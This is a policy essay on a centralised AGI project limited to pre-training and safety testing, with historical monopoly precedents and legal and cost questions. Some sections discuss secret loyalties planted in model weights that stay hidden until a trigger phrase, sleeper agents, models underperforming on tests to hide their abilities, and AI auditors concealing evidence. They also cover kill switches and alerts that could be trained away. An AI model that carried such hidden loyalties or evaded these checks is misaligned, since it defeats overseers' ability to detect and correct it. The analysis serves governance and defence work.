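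Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, such as racing or the theft of weights. If a government goes ahead, they recommend a partnership with private companies over nationalisation, with oversight by legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries. They also recommend formal rules against using AI for anyone's political gain and limits on any one official's power to act alone.

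They would let several organisations sell access to the project's models, and they support the growth of firms that specialise in fine-tuning, scaffolding and sales. A project limited to pre-training and safety testing fits this part of their advice well, but it would also need most of the other safeguards.

### A hidden loyalty in the shared model

A loyalty in the shared weights could affect all six companies' products at once, including any AI the companies used to check each other's products. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several providers, but warns that there is still a single point of failure if those providers all rely on one project's models.

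Later training might not remove the loyalty, because training mainly corrects behaviour that appears during training, and the loyalty could stay hidden until the model received a certain phrase. A company fine-tuning the model on scans probably would not see it, and so would have nothing to correct. A very large run of reinforcement learning might disturb the loyalty by accident, but nobody could rely on that.

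Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. In early 2025, such deception was basic and easy to discover, and training a model to do it took a lot of technical work. An executive would have had trouble hiding that work from colleagues, but might not need to involve any colleagues if capable research agents could do it instead.

On the other hand, the companies would give outsiders more chances to find the loyalty. If each of six companies had an independent 30% chance of finding it, the chance of at least one finding it would be 88% (1 − 0.7⁶). The chance would be lower if they all used the same tests, since tests that missed the loyalty at one company would miss it at the others. A company might also hesitate to report what it found, because doing so would expose a fault in its own product and anger its only supplier.

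How well the companies could search for a hidden loyalty depends on their access to the model. A company with the weights can study the model's internal activity, while one with API access sees only the answers. A company using sealed hardware could run only approved inspection programs. Forethought wants auditors to see the training data as well, and ideally the training code and the history of changes to it. The 2024 proposal does not guarantee the companies any of these. Restricting access to protect the weights from theft can therefore make a hidden loyalty harder to find. One compromise would be to use sealed hardware for the companies and give a few independent auditors the weights, data and code in a secure building.

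The auditors would probably need AI to search such a large model, and the best AI would come from the project. If that AI had the same loyalty as the model being audited, it might hide the evidence. The auditors could instead use models from before the merger, which would be more independent but might be too weak to find a well-hidden loyalty.

A digital fingerprint would protect against a simpler kind of tampering. The project could calculate a short code from the weights immediately after training and store it in several safe places. Any later change would alter the code, so companies could check that they had received the model the testers approved. The fingerprint would not detect a loyalty that someone had planted before the code was calculated.

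The division of tasks would help most if the companies received the base model and did the general post-training themselves. Forethought thinks staff who do post-training are well placed to insert secret loyalties, and recommends that different teams control different stages of development. The project's staff would then never work on the version that customers use. They could still plant a loyalty during pre-training, but it would have to survive later training by several companies, which the project's staff could not fully predict.

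### The proposed checks

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse proposes checks on a project that the US government controls directly. She leaves concentration of power outside the paper's scope. Most of her checks are meant to catch dangerous models, so Congress would have to adapt them to catch leaders who go beyond the project's two tasks.

Congress would give her board the legal power to forbid a training run or a particular internal use of a model. She suggests modelling its membership on bodies such as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five experts. The President appoints them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The most serious decisions would need a supermajority. If that meant two-thirds of five members, four would have to agree, so two could block a new model. The members would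 need the same access to data centres, documents and staff as contractors working on site have.

The board could fail if the President chose compliant members, or if the staff who prepared its evidence left something out. Its powers would also be too narrow to keep the project to its two tasks. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it to judge technical safety and, as far as possible, leave strategic uses of AI to others in government. If the director used a technically safe model to plan a political campaign, the board might have no power to intervene. Congress would have to let it decide whether each internal use belonged to one of those tasks.

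An inspector general could look for breaches. US government agencies already have inspectors who can demand records and hear from whistleblowers, and some large programmes, such as the reconstruction of Afghanistan, have had their own. The inspector would need logs showing who used the newest model, for what purpose and with how much computing power, because budgets and official reports would not show what the director had privately asked it. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that few people understand both AI and auditing. An inspector general also can't order the project to stop, and can be removed by the President, as more than a dozen were by President Trump in January 2025.

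A risk team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate it from the staff who manage the risks, because having to weigh dangers against benefits can distort their view of the dangers. The team would need the original test results, not managers' summaries. It would have no power of its own, so the board would have to act on its estimates. Nobody has a reliable method for such forecasts, so a director could dismiss an alarming one as guesswork.

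The team would also have to estimate how easily someone inside the project could use a model to gain power. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a project might tolerate more risk of concentrated power than of losing control of a model. That would be an odd choice for the limited project, whose main purpose is to prevent concentrated power.

Staff could raise concerns through a dissent channel. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews each complaint, ideally with members from outside the complainant's line of management. Staff can appeal the decision, and a representative can speak for those who want to stay anonymous. In the AI project, members of the audit team could sit on the panel.

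The panel would learn only what employees had noticed. A director could keep them from noticing much by dividing the work between teams that did not talk to each other, or by replacing most employees with AI agents. Employees might also fear losing their jobs if they reported a problem. US law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but such a danger is hard to prove when the risk is of a new kind. It is untested whether the law protects people who use a dissent channel.

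Employees need no special expertise to recognise that they are writing speeches for a candidate, so a channel for staff to raise objections might be better at keeping the project to its two tasks than at detecting dangerous models. Forethought also suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent outsiders if anyone asks for help with a coup. These alerts could still work after most of the staff had gone, unless someone trained the systems not to send them.

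Under Hastings-Woodhouse's pause rules, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by calling a designated colleague. While on duty, this colleague would have no contact with the model, so that it could not persuade them to let the run continue. Whoever halted the run might have to justify the decision to the audit and risk teams within an hour, and the board would decide if they could not resolve the matter. The board would also have to approve pre-training, post-training, any internal use, and any new permissions for the model.

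These decisions would rely heavily on test results. A model might do badly on a test to hide what it can do, and a secretly loyal model might do so on its leader's orders. Managers who believed China was catching up might also press the board to let training resume.

Board approval of internal use would be especially valuable for the limited project, because the board could let a model help with training research and nothing else. A pause in training would not stop anyone from misusing an existing model. Forethought suggests that people should have access to models that lack safeguards only through a system that logs their requests, or with several people's permission. It wants these controls to apply to senior executives too.

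Limits on automated research would restrict the most important power that the limited project keeps. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to decide how much authority AI systems may have, and the project to set a hard limit on how much those systems may speed up research. In her example, a 30-fold speed-up could require at least 30 times as many hours of human review. The Next Web reports that human review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code.

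To enforce a speed limit, the board would have to know how fast the research would have gone without the agents. Nobody can observe this directly, so the board would probably have to rely on the project's own estimate, and a project that wanted to go faster could understate how much the agents had sped up its research. AI reviewers could make up for the shortage of human reviewers, but they might have the same hidden loyalty as the agents whose work they were reviewing.

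### What would make the project obey

In Forethought's 2024 note, Davidson and Hadshar asked what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks and balances. The downstream companies might stop some breaches. If the project began selling API access, they would quickly notice that they were losing customers to it, and they would have the money and motive to sue. A project that did everything itself would have no such companies to restrain it. But the companies would have much less reason to object if officials used the newest model for surveillance, or if the project lobbied for something they also wanted.

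Forethought gives several reasons why checks might work even against a powerful leader. Removing a check often harms other powerful people, who may resist. A leader would also find it harder to justify removing a check that imposes little burden. And many people might seize power only if it were easy, so making it harder could prevent most attempts, even if a determined leader could still get round the checks.

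These arguments are fairly convincing as long as Congress, the courts and the companies are strong enough to resist the project. They would weaken as the project's lead grew, because all three would have less capable AI than the people they were trying to restrain. Legal limits might therefore work for the project's early models, but for much more capable ones, outsiders would also need to control something the project could not run without.

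MacAskill's international design, set out in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, includes some controls of this kind. Only half of the data centres would be in the US, the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches, and each founding member would hold part of the encrypted weights. Splitting the weights should make it hard for one country to unlock a stored copy alone, but the members would need the kill switches to stop a copy that was already running.

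A national project would have no foreign partners, but Congress could give similar powers to a court or an independent trustee. Having many kill switches would raise the risk of a wrongful shutdown. If nine people each had one, and each had an independent 2% chance of using it wrongly in a given year, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be 17% a year. If a shutdown required any three of them to agree, the chance would fall below 0.1%.

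Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centres to have no outside network connection, and notes that this rules out a remote shutdown device. Chips that need a licence to run, which she discusses as a way to enforce treaties, might solve this. If someone outside the project issued licences that lasted a month, the chips would stop unless that person renewed the licences. A courier could carry the new ones into the building. However, the technology might take several years to develop and deploy.

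All these measures would restrain the project's managers better than they would restrain a government that owned it. A President who controlled the army could send troops to any data centre in the US and order the trustee to hand over the licences. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to prepare for insiders trying to seize power, and says the response might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. The military could intervene only if the insiders did not already command it.

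## What happened to earlier monopolies restricted to one layer of an industry

Governments have confined powerful monopolies to one part of an industry before, sometimes for decades, and three cases resemble the limited project. Intelsat owned the satellites that carried international calls, while its member countries owned the ground stations. American courts kept the telephone company AT&T, and later the regional companies split off from it, out of neighbouring businesses. In Australia, the company that owns the national broadband network may sell only to retailers.

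### Intelsat

Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's international AGI project, began in 1964 with an interim agreement between the US and ten other countries. As Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains, members paid for the satellites, earned a return on their investment and could own earth stations, which exchange signals with the satellites. Outside companies built the satellites under competitive contracts. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created in 1962, managed the system and represented the US.

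Votes depended on how much each country used the system. The US started with 60.1%, and the agreement guaranteed it at least 50.5%, so nothing could pass without American support. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes, so the US had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so Europe could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

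The system reached every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. *The Great Satellite Shootout* (Cowhey and Aronson, 1985) reports that its capacity over the Atlantic grew by an average of 35% a year from 1965 to 1982, and that it cut its rates a dozen times in twenty years. A monopoly over one layer can evidently improve its service quickly and lower its prices, at least while its technology is advancing and customers have an alternative, which in this case was undersea cables.

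Callers benefited much less. Ground stations and local telephone connections made up about 90% of the cost of a transatlantic call, so halving the cost of the satellite link would have made the call only about 5% cheaper. In most countries, a national telephone monopoly sold the service, often at an enormous markup. Intelsat had also chosen low-power satellites that needed large, expensive earth stations, which made it hard to serve small users directly. Everyone on the ground had to adapt to that choice, much as downstream companies would have to adapt to the project's pre-training choices.

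The 1964 agreement required members to negotiate a permanent one. The US had accepted this requirement in return for a quick deal on favourable terms. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, however much the US used the system, and required Comsat to hand over management by 1979. It also included a procedure for members to set up separate satellite systems.

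Europe got its own system partly by threatening to stop using satellites if Intelsat refused. In 1983, a small American company called Orion asked for permission to launch a transatlantic satellite for large businesses. John Roberts, who later became Chief Justice, warned in a White House memo that approval would be the first breach in a profitable monopoly (Roberts 1983, *Letter to Craig Fuller Requesting Meeting*). Intelsat's consultants predicted that losing the monopoly would raise the cost of using its satellites by 15% to 36%, and Intelsat spent $2 million on lobbying in 1984. By early 1985, it had conceded that Orion would be allowed into the market.

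The US tried to limit the new satellites to private business lines, though Quello (1985), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello*, doubted that the restriction would hold. Fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's telephone traffic in the 1990s. After the Cold War, the US also had less reason to support a system designed partly to win friends in developing countries. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001, and in 2002 it bought the Comsat business that had resold its capacity.

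Intelsat's monopoly therefore eroded some time before the division between satellites and ground stations did. The division lasted partly because the countries that owned the ground stations, and earned money from them, also voted on Intelsat's decisions. The 2024 proposal gives downstream companies no vote in the project.

### Comsat as a wholesaler

Comsat was the only American company allowed to buy capacity from Intelsat. In 1965, news agencies, a newspaper, a television network and an airline asked how to buy that capacity from Comsat without going through a telephone or telegraph company. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated the industry, had to decide whether Comsat could sell to them.

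The FCC (1966) concluded that Comsat could legally sell directly to users but should ordinarily sell only to other carriers, meaning the telephone and telegraph companies. It made exceptions for unusual needs, such as NASA's communications for the Apollo programme, and for cases where the carriers refused a reasonable request.

The rule mainly protected the carriers. They could not launch their own satellites, so they depended on Comsat, which could have taken their most profitable customers. In 1965, the telegraph companies earned $20.2 million from leasing private lines, almost as much as their net operating revenue before tax of $20.3 million. The FCC feared that if the companies lost this business, they would raise prices for ordinary messages.

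AT&T offered telegraph companies circuits in its new transatlantic cables at the same price it charged final customers, so the companies could not resell them at a profit. In 1964, the FCC made AT&T share ownership of the cables and barred it from part of the market. A rule that a supplier must treat all customers equally is therefore not enough to protect resellers if the supplier may also sell to the public. If the pre-training project could sell API access to hospitals at the price it charged private companies, those companies would lose every customer who didn't need their fine-tuning.

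Keeping Comsat out of retail also led the carriers to prefer cables even when satellites were cheaper, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *ITT World Communications Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* (1984). Regulators let the carriers earn a return on their investments, which were mostly in cables, while renting a satellite circuit was only an expense. The FCC had to make them use cables and satellites in roughly equal proportions and pass on the savings. A downstream AI company might similarly steer customers towards a small model of its own, because it would not have to share the revenue with the project.

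The FCC began to relax the rule in 1978, when it let television networks buy from Comsat. In 1982, it dropped the general restriction, arguing that cables had become cheap enough to compete. In January 1984, the court threw out that decision because the FCC had not first considered whether the carriers should be able to buy directly from Intelsat and run their own earth stations. The FCC ruled again in 1985, and the companies returned to the D.C. Circuit in 1986 in *Western Union International, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*.

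The restriction was easy to drop because it had never been in the statute. In 1962, the FCC's chairman asked Congress several times to add it, but Congress kept wording that left the choice to the FCC. The FCC was also short of staff. GAO's *FCC Needs To Monitor A Changing International Telecommunications Market* (1983), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the FCC did not track the market and could not tell whether its decisions were increasing competition.

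By the 1990s, customers were complaining about having to buy through Comsat. The FCC's *Direct Access to the INTELSAT System* (1999) let them buy from Intelsat at the rates its members paid, as 94 other countries already did. The FCC estimated that they would save between 10% and 71% of what Comsat charged, before a surcharge of 5.58% to cover some of Comsat's costs. Having to buy through a single middleman had been expensive for customers. The limited project would have more than five companies selling access, and competition between them should help keep prices down, but customers would still have no right to buy from the project if those companies charged too much.

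### AT&T's two settlements

For much of the twentieth century, AT&T ran most of the American telephone network and made its own equipment. The government sued in 1949 to split off the manufacturing business. Under a 1956 consent decree, a settlement approved by a court, AT&T kept that business but agreed to stay within regulated communications. It could not, for example, sell computers on the open market, although its researchers had invented the transistor. It also had to license all its existing patents royalty-free.

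*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect of the free licences by comparing AT&T's patents with similar patents owned by others. It found that the decree increased later inventions building on AT&T's patents by 17%, and that most of the increase came from young and small companies. Watzinger and colleagues reported in the version published in 2020 that the increase lasted but occurred only outside telecommunications.

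This pattern fits the reasoning behind the limited project fairly well. In telecommunications, AT&T still supplied most of its own equipment, so a newcomer with a free patent had few customers to sell to. In other industries, newcomers could use the patents without having to compete with AT&T. However, the study measured only the effect of the licences, so it cannot show how much confining AT&T to one business contributed. The comparison is also limited because a patent discloses how an invention works, while a company with API access to a model learns much less about how to build one.

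The 1956 restriction lasted about 28 years. It became harder to apply as telephone exchanges turned into computers and computers began to communicate over telephone lines. In 1982, AT&T settled another antitrust case by agreeing to give up its local telephone companies, and in exchange the government released it from the 1956 restriction. The break-up took effect in January 1984.

The local companies, grouped into seven regional ones, were then barred from offering long-distance calls between regions, making telephone equipment or selling information services. Each regional company controlled the wires into its customers' homes, which every long-distance company needed, and the government feared that the regional companies would favour their own services as AT&T had done.

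Judge Harold Greene, who had approved the settlement, enforced these limits, and the regional companies repeatedly asked him for exemptions. In 1987, the Justice Department recommended lifting many of the restrictions it had negotiated five years earlier. Greene refused most of these changes, but an appeals court told him to reconsider the ban on information services. He lifted it in 1991, making clear that he would have kept it if the choice had been his.

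Congress replaced the settlement with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. A regional company could offer long-distance service to its own customers, but only in states where it had first opened its local network to competitors. The FCC gave the first approval in New York in December 1999 and the last in late 2003. In 2005, SBC, one of the seven regional companies, bought AT&T and took its name.

The restrictions on the regional companies lasted between about 7 and 20 years. The companies were private and their shareholders wanted them to grow, so they had reason to lobby for entry to every neighbouring market closed to them. A publicly owned project would have no such shareholders, though its managers might still want a bigger role. The 1996 law also made some use of the pressure by requiring the companies to open their networks in return for entry to new markets. Congress could not easily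 offer the pre-training project a similar bargain, since letting it into retail would defeat the purpose of the proposal.

### NBN Co

Australia's government set up NBN Co in 2009 to build and run a national broadband network. According to LIRNEasia's *NBN Australia Legislative Framework governance and access arrangements* (2014), NBN Co was meant to be wholesale-only from the start. Households buy broadband from retailers, which rent capacity from NBN Co. This is probably the closest precedent for the limited AI project, because a public body owns the expensive shared part and private companies compete to sell the service.

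The Australian Government's *National Broadband Network Companies Act 2011* restricts NBN Co to wholesale supply, with exemptions for bodies such as transport authorities and suppliers of electricity, gas and water. According to the Australian Department of Infrastructure, NBN Co may not discriminate between creditworthy customers who accept its terms. It must publish what it offers and report any special terms to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which publishes them.

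NBN Co has nevertheless favoured some retailers. According to Technology Decisions' *ACCC warns NBN Co for discriminatory practices*, the company admitted giving retailers different terms while it was upgrading its network for business customers. It also told one retailer the likely prices of a new business service months before telling the others. The ACCC called this a serious breach and issued a formal warning, but found no evidence of specific harm. TelecomTV's *NBN wrist-slap shows single network does not mean level playing field* pointed out that a network owner without a retail business is supposed to have no reason to favour any retailer.

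A wholesaler has reasons to tell one customer about a new service before the rest. A large customer can help it launch the service, and a deal with one experienced company is quicker than talks with twenty. The pre-training project would have the same reasons to show one downstream company its next model early. Months of notice would be worth far more in AI than in broadband, so a warning after the event would do little for the other companies.

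The duty not to discriminate can also rule out harmless deals. In 2014, the ACCC supported keeping NBN Co out of retail. But it recommended reviewing the ban on discrimination once more of the network was built, because the ban might prevent efficient deals that did not reduce competition. Parliament amended the ban in 2020 but did not remove it.

Prices caused a longer dispute. NBN Co charged retailers for each connection and for the capacity their customers shared. A retailer could save money by buying less capacity, but its customers would then have slow connections in the evening. Retailers complained that the charges left them too little profit, while NBN Co needed the money to pay for building the network.

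NBN Co sets out its prices and terms in an undertaking that the ACCC has to approve. According to the ACCC's *What we do in regulating NBN services*, the regulator accepted the first undertaking in December 2013. NBN Co proposed changes but withdrew them in June 2017, then proposed others in May 2019, while the ACCC was considering whether to intervene over basic plans. The ACCC accepted a revised undertaking in October 2023, which phased out the separate charge for capacity on most household plans. The pricing model for the limited project has the same difficulty, because a low wholesale price helps users but may not recover the investment. NBN Co and the ACCC took about a decade to settle this, even though the service changed slowly.

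Competition between retailers has survived. Telstra, the former telephone monopoly, is still the largest, but smaller companies have won customers from it. They all sell connections over the same network, so they compete mainly on price, customer service and how much capacity they buy. Downstream AI companies could differentiate their products much more if they had enough freedom to fine-tune the model.

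The original law was also meant to protect NBN Co from competitors. Other companies that built fast networks for households after the start of 2011 generally had to be wholesale-only too, as Utility Magazine's *Superfast networks opened to wholesale access* describes. Australia's *Telecommunications Legislation Amendment (Competition and Consumer) Act 2020* let such companies sell to the public if they kept their wholesale and retail businesses separate, but NBN Co stayed wholesale-only. The government had planned to sell NBN Co eventually, but in October 2024 it introduced a bill to keep the company in public ownership.

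### How long the limits lasted

| Body | What it was limited to | Who enforced the limit | Main pressure against it | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Satellites | Member countries | Rival satellites and cables | 37 years, until privatisation |
| Comsat | Mostly wholesale | FCC | Large customers who wanted to buy directly | 16 years, then disputed in court |
| AT&T | Regulated communications | Justice Department and a federal court | Computers and telephones merging | 28 years |
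| Regional telephone companies | Mainly local service | A federal judge | The companies' wish to expand | About 7 to 20 years |
| NBN Co | Wholesale | ACCC, under a statute | Disputes over price and equal treatment | Since 2011 |

These periods are long enough to matter, since keeping the AI project within its tasks for even ten years might cover the whole period in which AI overtakes human researchers. NBN Co's restriction has also survived two changes of government, in 2013 and 2022, which suggests that a clear statute and public ownership work well together. But five examples are too few to show which features made a limit last, and the bodies differed in many other ways.

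New technology blurred several of the boundaries. Regulators could easily tell a telephone company from a computer company in 1956, but not so easily by 1980. Developers are already blurring the line between pre-training and later training, and the process may take a few years instead of a few decades. A regulator would need the power to redraw the line without waiting for Congress. However, the FCC had similar power over Comsat and used it to drop the restriction.

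### Where the comparison fails

The pre-training project's research agents could widen its lead even if it obeyed every restriction on sales. By contrast, Intelsat's first satellite, which had 240 telephone circuits, could not help engineers design the later model that had 12,000. Those engineers worked for outside contractors and could take their knowledge to other companies.

A telephone network could do little for its owner beyond carrying messages. Communications networks could be used for spying, and from 1945 to 1975 three American telegraph companies secretly gave the government copies of international telegrams. The rule that kept Comsat out of retail did not stop this, because the companies were not selling anything new. But people still had to read the telegrams and decide what to do with them. A capable AI model could read the messages, pick out the government's critics and plan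 how to discredit them. It could also write software, design weapons or advise a candidate.

If Comsat had broken its limits by selling a circuit to an airline, there would have been a contract and a bill, and a telegraph company would have objected. Private use of a model would be harder to detect because it would leave customers and competitors no such evidence. The historical limits mostly covered sales, which outsiders could observe, so they are a poor guide to whether anyone could enforce a limit on private use.

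The earlier monopolies also faced alternatives that their regulators had not banned. Cables competed with Intelsat's satellites from the beginning, and better cables eventually took much of its business. Governments that needed secure communications built their own military satellites. Under the 2024 proposal, nobody else in the West could pre-train a frontier model, so a company with a better method or a dissatisfied customer could not build a domestic rival unless the law changed.

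The US gave up much of its control over Intelsat in 1973 partly because it had expected other countries to catch up. It had accepted less influence later in exchange for a quick agreement and control over early decisions. Forethought notes that the US might be less willing to make such a trade over AGI if it expected its dominance to grow. A government in that position would have little reason to promise a renegotiation, and its partners would have less power to hold it to one.

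## Whether such a project could be set up today

Congress created Comsat in 1962, before anyone was selling telephone calls by satellite, but a pre-training project would have to take over work that several very large companies already do. Anthropic, for example, was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A government would need the legal power to stop such companies from pre-training, and enough money to pay for whatever it took from them.

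### What existing law allows

An American President would probably start with the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the President control the distribution of scarce materials and facilities, and make companies fill defence orders before other orders. In a footnote to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse describes how this might produce a single developer. The government would make AI companies accept contracts for the project, then direct so much computing power to it that nobody else could do a frontier training run. She writes that the Act, read literally, appears to allow this, but that people dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

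The Act's limits would make such a project harder to set up. Before controlling the civilian market in a material, the President must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that meeting defence needs would otherwise seriously disrupt normal supply. A court might accept this for AI chips in an emergency, but a permanent monopoly would be harder to justify. The power to prioritise defence orders excludes employment contracts, so the President could not use it to make researchers work for the project. The original Act let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so.

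In February 2026 the government came close to testing the Act on Anthropic, whose military contract ruled out using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to compel the company. Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the legal answer depended on what the government demanded, and that the Act's ambiguities could help either side. An order to supply the existing model without those restrictions might count as an ordinary order for an existing product. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would look more like a demand for a new product, which the Act does not clearly authorise. Ordering a company to pre-train the project's next model would raise the same difficulty.

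An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* said that the government had never used the Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service. According to Lawfare, the administration then apparently dropped its threat to use the Act and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead.

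In September, President Trump said that the Defense Production Act and other existing laws were enough to deal with threats from AI. But Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reported that the Act was due to expire in December and that experts considered it untested on frontier models. Some people also want to narrow it. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that it has become a general-purpose tool for presidents to intervene in the economy.

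The Act also offers a less coercive route. It protects companies from antitrust claims if they cooperate on defence under a government-approved agreement. Developers could use such an agreement to pool their pre-training, but any of them could leave, and it would not bind a company that never joined.

### What Congress would have to add

A President might be able to create a single developer under existing law, but limiting it to pre-training and testing would be much harder. The limits would be terms in a contract, which the next President could renegotiate, so lasting limits would need a statute.

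| Step | What a President might do now | What a statute would add |
|---|---|---|
| Stop outside frontier pre-training | Direct scarce chips to the project | A ban, with a threshold and a regulator to enforce it |
| Gather computers | Buy or rent them, with priority over other customers | Long-term funding and perhaps compulsory purchase |
| Recruit staff | Hire them or pay a contractor | Pay high enough to compete with AI companies |
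| Confine the project to its tasks | Write limits into its contracts | A list of permitted tasks and an independent board |
| Share near-frontier models | Write a sharing rule into its contracts | A duty to share, with deadlines and controls on price |
| Choose downstream companies | Leave it to officials | Published conditions and a right of appeal |

Congress has created a similar monopoly before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of all material that could sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and of nearly all the plants that made it. Private companies ran many of the plants under contract. In 1954, Congress allowed companies to build and own reactors under licence. The 1946 Act is a useful precedent for banning private work at the most dangerous stage, but the government had few private owners to buy out because it had paid for almost the whole industry during the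 war.

### The cost of taking over

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, which courts usually base on market value. Anthropic was worth $1.8 trillion after its first day of trading, including share options and similar rights. OpenAI is reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Buying both would therefore cost about $3 trillion, more than 40% of annual federal spending. The government would still have to deal with Google, Meta and SpaceX, whose AI work has no share price of its own.

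A limited project would need chips, data, training methods and staff, but it would not need to buy whole companies, since they could keep their products and customers. The largest uncertainty is whether the government would also have to pay for the business that companies lost because of the ban. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court ruled that Kansas owed nothing to a brewer whose brewery had lost most of its value when the state banned alcohol. The government could argue that dangerous AI training is similar. But courts now also consider how much an owner has lost and what that owner could reasonably have expected. The companies could also argue that the project would carry on the activity it had taken from them, whereas Kansas did not go into brewing itself.

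Suppose the ban cut a company's value from $1.5 trillion to $1 trillion. If a court treated the ban as a taking of property, the government might owe $500 billion. Otherwise, the government would have to pay only for the machines, models and other property it actually took.

Governments sometimes pay more than the law requires to get a company's cooperation. In 2011, NBN Co, the Australian government's broadband company, agreed to a deal worth about A$11 billion to Telstra. The deal let NBN Co use Telstra's underground ducts and gradually move Telstra's customers to the new network. A similar deal with AI developers would probably be faster than years of lawsuits, and speed would matter more than it did for broadband.

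Part of the cost would be computing contracts that companies have already signed. According to an opinion article, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it. On those figures, it would owe about $414 billion even if it were no longer allowed to pre-train. The project could take over some of these contracts, reducing the company's losses and getting computers without having to build new data centres.

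However, these computers would not work together as a single machine at first. Anthropic trains on both Amazon's and Google's chips, while other developers rely mostly on Nvidia's, and software written for one kind of chip needs a lot of work to run well on another. Links between distant data centres are also much slower than links within a building. The project might spend its first year making its new computers work together, and the West's lead over China could shrink in that time.

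Staff would be harder to acquire. Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the offering price, and The Paypers expects the listing to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper, so few of them would need a government salary. The government could hire a contractor to run the project, as it hired the University of California to run the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. An existing AI developer that took the contract would have to give up its product business, because otherwise it would be supplying its own competitors. A new organisation made up of the developers' pre-training teams would avoid this conflict of interest, as long as its staff sold their shares in the downstream companies.

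### Which companies would gain

Companies that now both pre-train models and sell products built on them would lose control over the model that all their products depend on. Anthropic, for example, can now plan pre-training, later training and products together, and move chips between them. Under the limited project, it would be one of more than five companies adapting the same model, and would have less to distinguish it from the others.

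Anthropic would also have lower costs. It spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Less than a third of that went on serving customers, leaving about $6 billion for other work, including training and research. The project would take over part of that expense, though Anthropic would have to pay for access to the project's models.

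The leading developer would lose the most, because its competitors would have a model as good as its own. A developer that had fallen behind might welcome the change for the same reason. Firms such as Cursor, which already fine-tune other companies' models, would also benefit, since their supplier could no longer launch a rival product. Google would lose the pre-training of Gemini but could rent its chips and data centres to the project. Nvidia would have one very large customer in place of several, and that customer could probably bargain for lower prices.

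Integrated developers would be the obvious candidates to become downstream companies. Six companies signed the White House accord on AI safety in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Nvidia mainly sells chips, which leaves five that develop their own models or, in SpaceX's case, own a developer. The 2024 proposal calls for more than five companies, so the government would have to include at least one other company.

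The project would also have to look at who owns the downstream companies, because two of them might compete less hard if one owned a large part of the other. Anthropic, for example, planned to sell another $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Auctioning places would make this worse by favouring the richest firms. It would be better to admit any company that met published standards for security and independence, or to reserve some places for newcomers if security required a limit on numbers.

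### Whether centralisation is coming anyway

Setting up the project would be easier to justify if the industry were heading for a single developer anyway. The usual reason to expect this is the rising cost of training, but several developers can survive if customers spend enough to cover each one's costs. Davidson and Hadshar accept that a single developer might still be cheaper for society, because competing developers each pay for similar training runs. But markets do not always produce the cheapest arrangement, and competition may generate enough new ideas to justify the extra cost.

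On current figures, the market appears able to support several developers. At the end of October 2026, Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year, and OpenAI had recently told investors that its own had reached $50 billion. In the first half of the year, Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion was about 1.8 times what it spent on computing, despite strong competitors. Its spending commitments of at least $518 billion average about $52 billion a year over the decade, which it could afford at its present rate of sales. If a price war halved its revenue, it could no longer afford them, and a merger would look more likely.

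A second argument is that one developer might automate AI research and leave everyone else behind. It could then gain what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. Davidson usually defines this as controlling more than 99% of economic output, with the ability to do so indefinitely. Only one developer would then matter, even though no law had merged them. Davidson and Hadshar are very worried about this, but think the limits they suggest for a leading developer, such as forced sales of older weights, could make the risk very low. The limits would have to be in place before the leader pulled away.

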